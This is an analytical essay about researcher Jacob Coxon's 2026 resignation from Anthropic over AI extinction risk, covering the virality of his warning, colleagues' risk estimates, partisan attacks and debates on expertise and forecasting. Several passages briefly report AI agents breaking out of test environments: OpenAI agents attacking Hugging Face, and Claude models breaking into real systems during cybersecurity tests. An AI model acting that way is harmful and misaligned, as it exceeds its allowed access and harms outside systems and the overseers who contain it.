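Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X and an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied at Cambridge, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes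 him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and says he had moved to safety research a week before he left.

Coxon wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) reproduces much of the thread, in which he claimed that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose their words to sound sensible in the press, which Kuran and Sunstein would call knowledge falsification. Coxon was in a position to have heard such private remarks.

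He was less specific about misconduct. *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will "cut corners". He also thought the staff's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing on. He released no document and described no hidden accident. He mainly offered testimony about what his colleagues believed and where he thought the race was heading.

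Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that this made him harder to dismiss, since most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe. Neither article gives the value of the shares, so nobody can compare his loss with the one Kokotajlo risked. He also kept his OpenAI shares.

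Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also highlights this point. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at 70% unless governments regulated AI more strongly or the laboratories agreed to slow down.

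Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

### Counting the views

Lichtenberg's article in *Fortune* gives the view counts that people usually compare: more than 100 million for Coxon's post, 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. The magazine says its journalists used generative AI to help research the article and that an editor checked the facts.

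Other reports support the figure for Coxon. Mills reported over 115 million views about a day after the post, and paddo reported 169 million by 13 September. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) gives an only slightly higher count, more than 170 million, by 25 September, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. Paddo says Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike. That agrees with *Fortune*, but paddo wrote three days later and may have used *Fortune*'s number.

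| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Role | Co-led OpenAI's superalignment team | Anthropic safeguards researcher | Anthropic researcher for four months |
| Best-known words | "Shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | "Kill us all" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 115 million in about a day |

Sharma's view count covers only his post's first 48 hours and may have grown since, but Coxon's post had more than a hundred times as many views after the same amount of time. Lichtenberg is wrong to write that "over 100 million accounts on X" sent a message about the Overton window, because X adds a view whenever the post appears on a user's screen and can count the same person several times. Many of those people scrolled past the post, and others read it and disagreed.

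### Why this post

Leike described a company neglecting its safety work, while Coxon said that his colleagues thought they might kill everyone, and gave a date. Lichtenberg calls their posts "nearly identical", but a general reader with no interest in OpenAI's priorities could still react to Coxon's.

Hubinger's confirmation made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. Hubinger's post had 37.2 million views by 10 September, six times as many as Leike's. It gave journalists a second story the next morning, with a number in it, but it can't explain how Coxon's thread took off, because it was a reply to that thread. There was some precedent for such agreement from senior figures, since in 2024 Altman had answered Leike by saying he was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

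Recent news about AI had also prepared the audience for Coxon's warning. When Leike gave his, most people had seen AI systems do little more than tasks such as writing emails. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be in a closed test. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he feared nobody was ready for the consequences of rapidly growing machine intelligence. The Polish station RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* adds that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

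Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the large buildings of chips that run AI. Three separate trackers found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who resent an AI company over their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that it is reckless. But people can dislike data centres without fearing extinction, and Lichtenberg has no evidence that those who dislike them shared Coxon's post.

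The July letter appeared after the Hugging Face attack, when data centres were already unpopular, and its signatories were far more senior than Coxon. According to Lichtenberg, it still drew a far weaker political response than he did. So the incidents and the resentment probably don't explain the response to Coxon by themselves. More than a thousand employees asking for pacing tools is also a less dramatic story than one young man giving up his job because he thinks everyone may die.

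Chance and early help may account for much of the rest, because sharing multiplies small differences. If each round of sharing brings a post 1.5 times as many new viewers as the round before, then after 15 rounds it reaches about 438 times as many people per round as it did at first. For a second post that grows 1.2 times per round, the figure is about 15. The first post then reaches 28 times as many people per round as the second, the same ratio as between Coxon and Leike, although it was only 25% better at getting people to pass it on.

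Well-known accounts with very different followers shared Coxon's warning. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, a Turkish report, lists the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. Most of them couldn't have checked what Coxon said, but their followers saw famous people taking it seriously, which is how a cascade grows.

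### "A target of the right"

At first the alarm crossed party lines. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. By then conservative commentators had begun to attack Coxon himself, and the *Washington Post* reported that critics were calling him a plant whose job was to frighten lawmakers into regulating the industry. The blogger Althouse (2026) took her title, *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, from his reply. She distrusted the newspaper's account of him but hated to see the issue become a fight between left and right, which reminded her of climate change.

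Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) collected the accusations:

- Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than two months, according to a writer who relied partly on a conference photograph from July.
- He had almost no following on X before the post, yet had arranged an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.
- Three "AI-doomer advocates", one of them Kokotajlo, reposted him within 15 minutes.
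- In 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic.

Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved his claims. The scholarship and the early reposts suggest that he belonged to a circle already worried about AI, which is fair to consider when judging his claims, but they don't show that anyone paid him to resign.

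RedState later repeated a more serious charge from Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. On 9 September, Fox News's Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming out as a whistleblower, and Coxon answered "Not at all". Pirate Wires obtained an email from the same day in which DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm whose clients include Yudkowsky, tried to book him for an interview. Two people with direct knowledge also said the firm was working with him. Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and acknowledged that about ten people in a group chat helped to spread it.

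If the Pirate Wires report is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading, and that is a reason to trust his other statements a little less, including his accounts of private conversations. But Hubinger and Benton confirmed his main statement under their own names. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that Pirate Wires disputed only how spontaneous the campaign was, not the warning. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* adds that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have a better image. Ten friends and a publicist may have helped the post start spreading, but they can't account for how far it spread.

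Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, rejected Coxon's forecast but defended his character. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 10 September that people apparently on the right were trying to "assassinate Coxon's character". He had seen lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, possibly from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. He thought it absurd to describe someone who had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee.

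NDTV had read Coxon's loss of his shares as a sign of sincerity, but RedState used the loss against him, writing that because none had vested, he had "no financial skin in the game at Anthropic". If he had stayed two more months and kept the shares, critics could have said he had cashed in first.

### Subpoenas and a false doomer

Organisations that criticised the companies also faced legal pressure. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. He was later one of the three people Townhall noticed reposting Coxon.

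OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk was behind them. That was reasonable to ask about an organisation that had joined the case, but it is a weaker justification for demanding messages about a state bill or pursuing groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He denied any funding from Musk and said insurers would no longer cover his organisation. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

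"Doomer" had become a word for a political opponent. Townhall called Moskovitz a "well-known AI-doomer", although its complaint was mostly about his money. Obsolete reports that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked an industry-backed group, Build American AI, to an X account named "Doomers are dumb" and to an account named "John Doomer", which was apparently on the other side. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before someone attacked Altman's property. If they are right, an industry group helped create the image of the violent doomer that its allies then complained about.

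Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political fund that spends millions opposing candidates who want to regulate AI. A contractor for Build American AI also used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry, according to Johnston. Leading the Future replied that an outside supplier had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

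### Who counts as an expert

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the writer Philip Ball (2026) objected to the way journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger, though he thought both were acting in good faith. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether he had anything more to offer, because anyone who read the news could have given the same answer. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10% either.

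Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that the agents reached Hugging Face because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet. On that account, the attack was a failure of ordinary security, and the operators could have switched the system off had they been paying attention. Journalists who wrote that the AI had "gone rogue" were shifting the blame from the company to the machine.

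A month after the resignation, Ball returned to the subject in *Prospect* magazine with *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic with years-old claims. He complained that most coverage assumed the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender, who had also criticized the 2023 statement, similarly lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball argued that Silicon Valley had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that their warnings draw on this myth as much as their promises do.

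Ball is right that training language models doesn't qualify anyone to say how a war or an epidemic would go. Marcus made the same point in more detail, arguing that someone who grants that a machine could be superintelligent and hostile still has to explain how it would kill every single person. He said he had never seen a doomer do this "with nuance and sophistication". One person on X had asked Coxon how AI could kill us all without a nuclear or biological weapon, and another had asked what its "physical actuator" would be.

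But the objection applies to only part of what Coxon and Hubinger said. Outsiders can't easily find out what employees privately believe or whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling a superintelligence, so someone who works there is the best available witness on these questions. Marcus valued the thread for this reason. But what they said about whether extinction would follow should be judged only on the reasons they gave.

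Ball's rule is also hard to apply fairly. If insiders are too involved to trust and outsiders have not seen the systems, there is nobody left to ask. Scott Alexander made roughly this complaint in 2015. Pachocki and Hubinger also had something to lose by alarming the public about their own employers, and people who speak against their own interests usually deserve more belief. Critics who regard the alarm as advertising would reply that it serves the employees' interests.

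Marcus thinks these warnings serve the companies, whatever the speaker intends. Earlier in 2026, he argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who kept saying superhuman AI was near had given the companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology. In September he added that investors "toss in billions more" every time doomers cry extinction. He gave no figures to show that warnings raised the money, and ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for most of it.

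### Guesses with decimals

Hubinger's "more than 10%" spread more widely than his reasons for it, which the post did not give. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared the way employees were swapping such numbers to a late-night student conversation, and questioned where the estimates came from. It also warned left-leaning readers against reflexively dismissing everything from the AI companies as a scare.

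The Irish Times published a forecast considerably more alarming than anything Hubinger wrote. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", and Coxon had said that his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The newspaper combined the two into a "more than 10 per cent chance" of extinction by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited the forecast to the whistleblower.

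The newspaper was introducing an interview with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who had just written a book about prediction. Véliz says that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's wishes influence them. She argues that predictions vary widely because "we are clueless", and compares two studies. In one, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, a group of 89 that included superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century.

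The comparison overstates the disagreement, because the first group considered a less complete disaster over a period a century longer, but an eightyfold gap is still hard to explain that way. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth, so she doesn't treat all guesses as equally bad. If we really are clueless, we have no more reason to feel safe than to panic.

Her other objection, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that frightened people may become paralysed or hand more power to those who promise to protect them, and here that could mean the companies that created the danger. She also compares AI executives to bankers before 2008, because the people making the decisions don't carry most of the risk. Coxon makes a very similar complaint, that such a gamble should not start "from a private company's Slack", although he and Véliz disagree about how likely the disaster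 is.

### What alarm now earns

By September 2026, an AI researcher who said that the technology might kill everyone could expect people to listen, whereas Krueger's labmates in Montreal had earlier looked at him as if he were crazy. Hubinger said so while working at Anthropic, and his chief executive then agreed with most of what Coxon had written. Altman told *Fortune* that listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes credited Coxon with helping to cause the delay, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned it anyway. If he did contribute, he probably made his own OpenAI shares harder to sell.

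Even people who write about the danger from outside the companies no longer struggle to get attention. People worried about AI can now also impose social penalties on their critics, as well as suffer them. After Scott Alexander publicly challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI, podcasters and debating societies sent Alexander many offers to host it. Pinker, who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising, declined and denied having made personal attacks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answered Pinker's arguments and called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

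The penalty for voicing fears about AI has therefore shrunk most among colleagues, at least at Anthropic, where the staff had long taken the danger seriously. Much of the remaining penalty comes from strangers with political or commercial reasons to object, and it falls on people who become well known or campaign for laws. An employee who tells her manager that she is frightened risks less than she would have in 2015, but if she tells a hundred million people, strangers will search her old photographs and scholarships for signs of a plot. Nobody has counted the employees who left quietly, or who read about Coxon's treatment and decided to say nothing.

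A warning is also less convincing when the person giving it is rewarded, and Coxon now has admirers in the Senate. He had arranged a newspaper interview and may have had a publicist, so he was certainly hoping for an audience. But he could hardly have expected this much attention from what had happened after earlier resignations. Sharma's warning, seven months before his, had drawn about a million views in two days. The next employee to resign will know what happened to Coxon, so listeners will have more reason to wonder whether she wanted the same.
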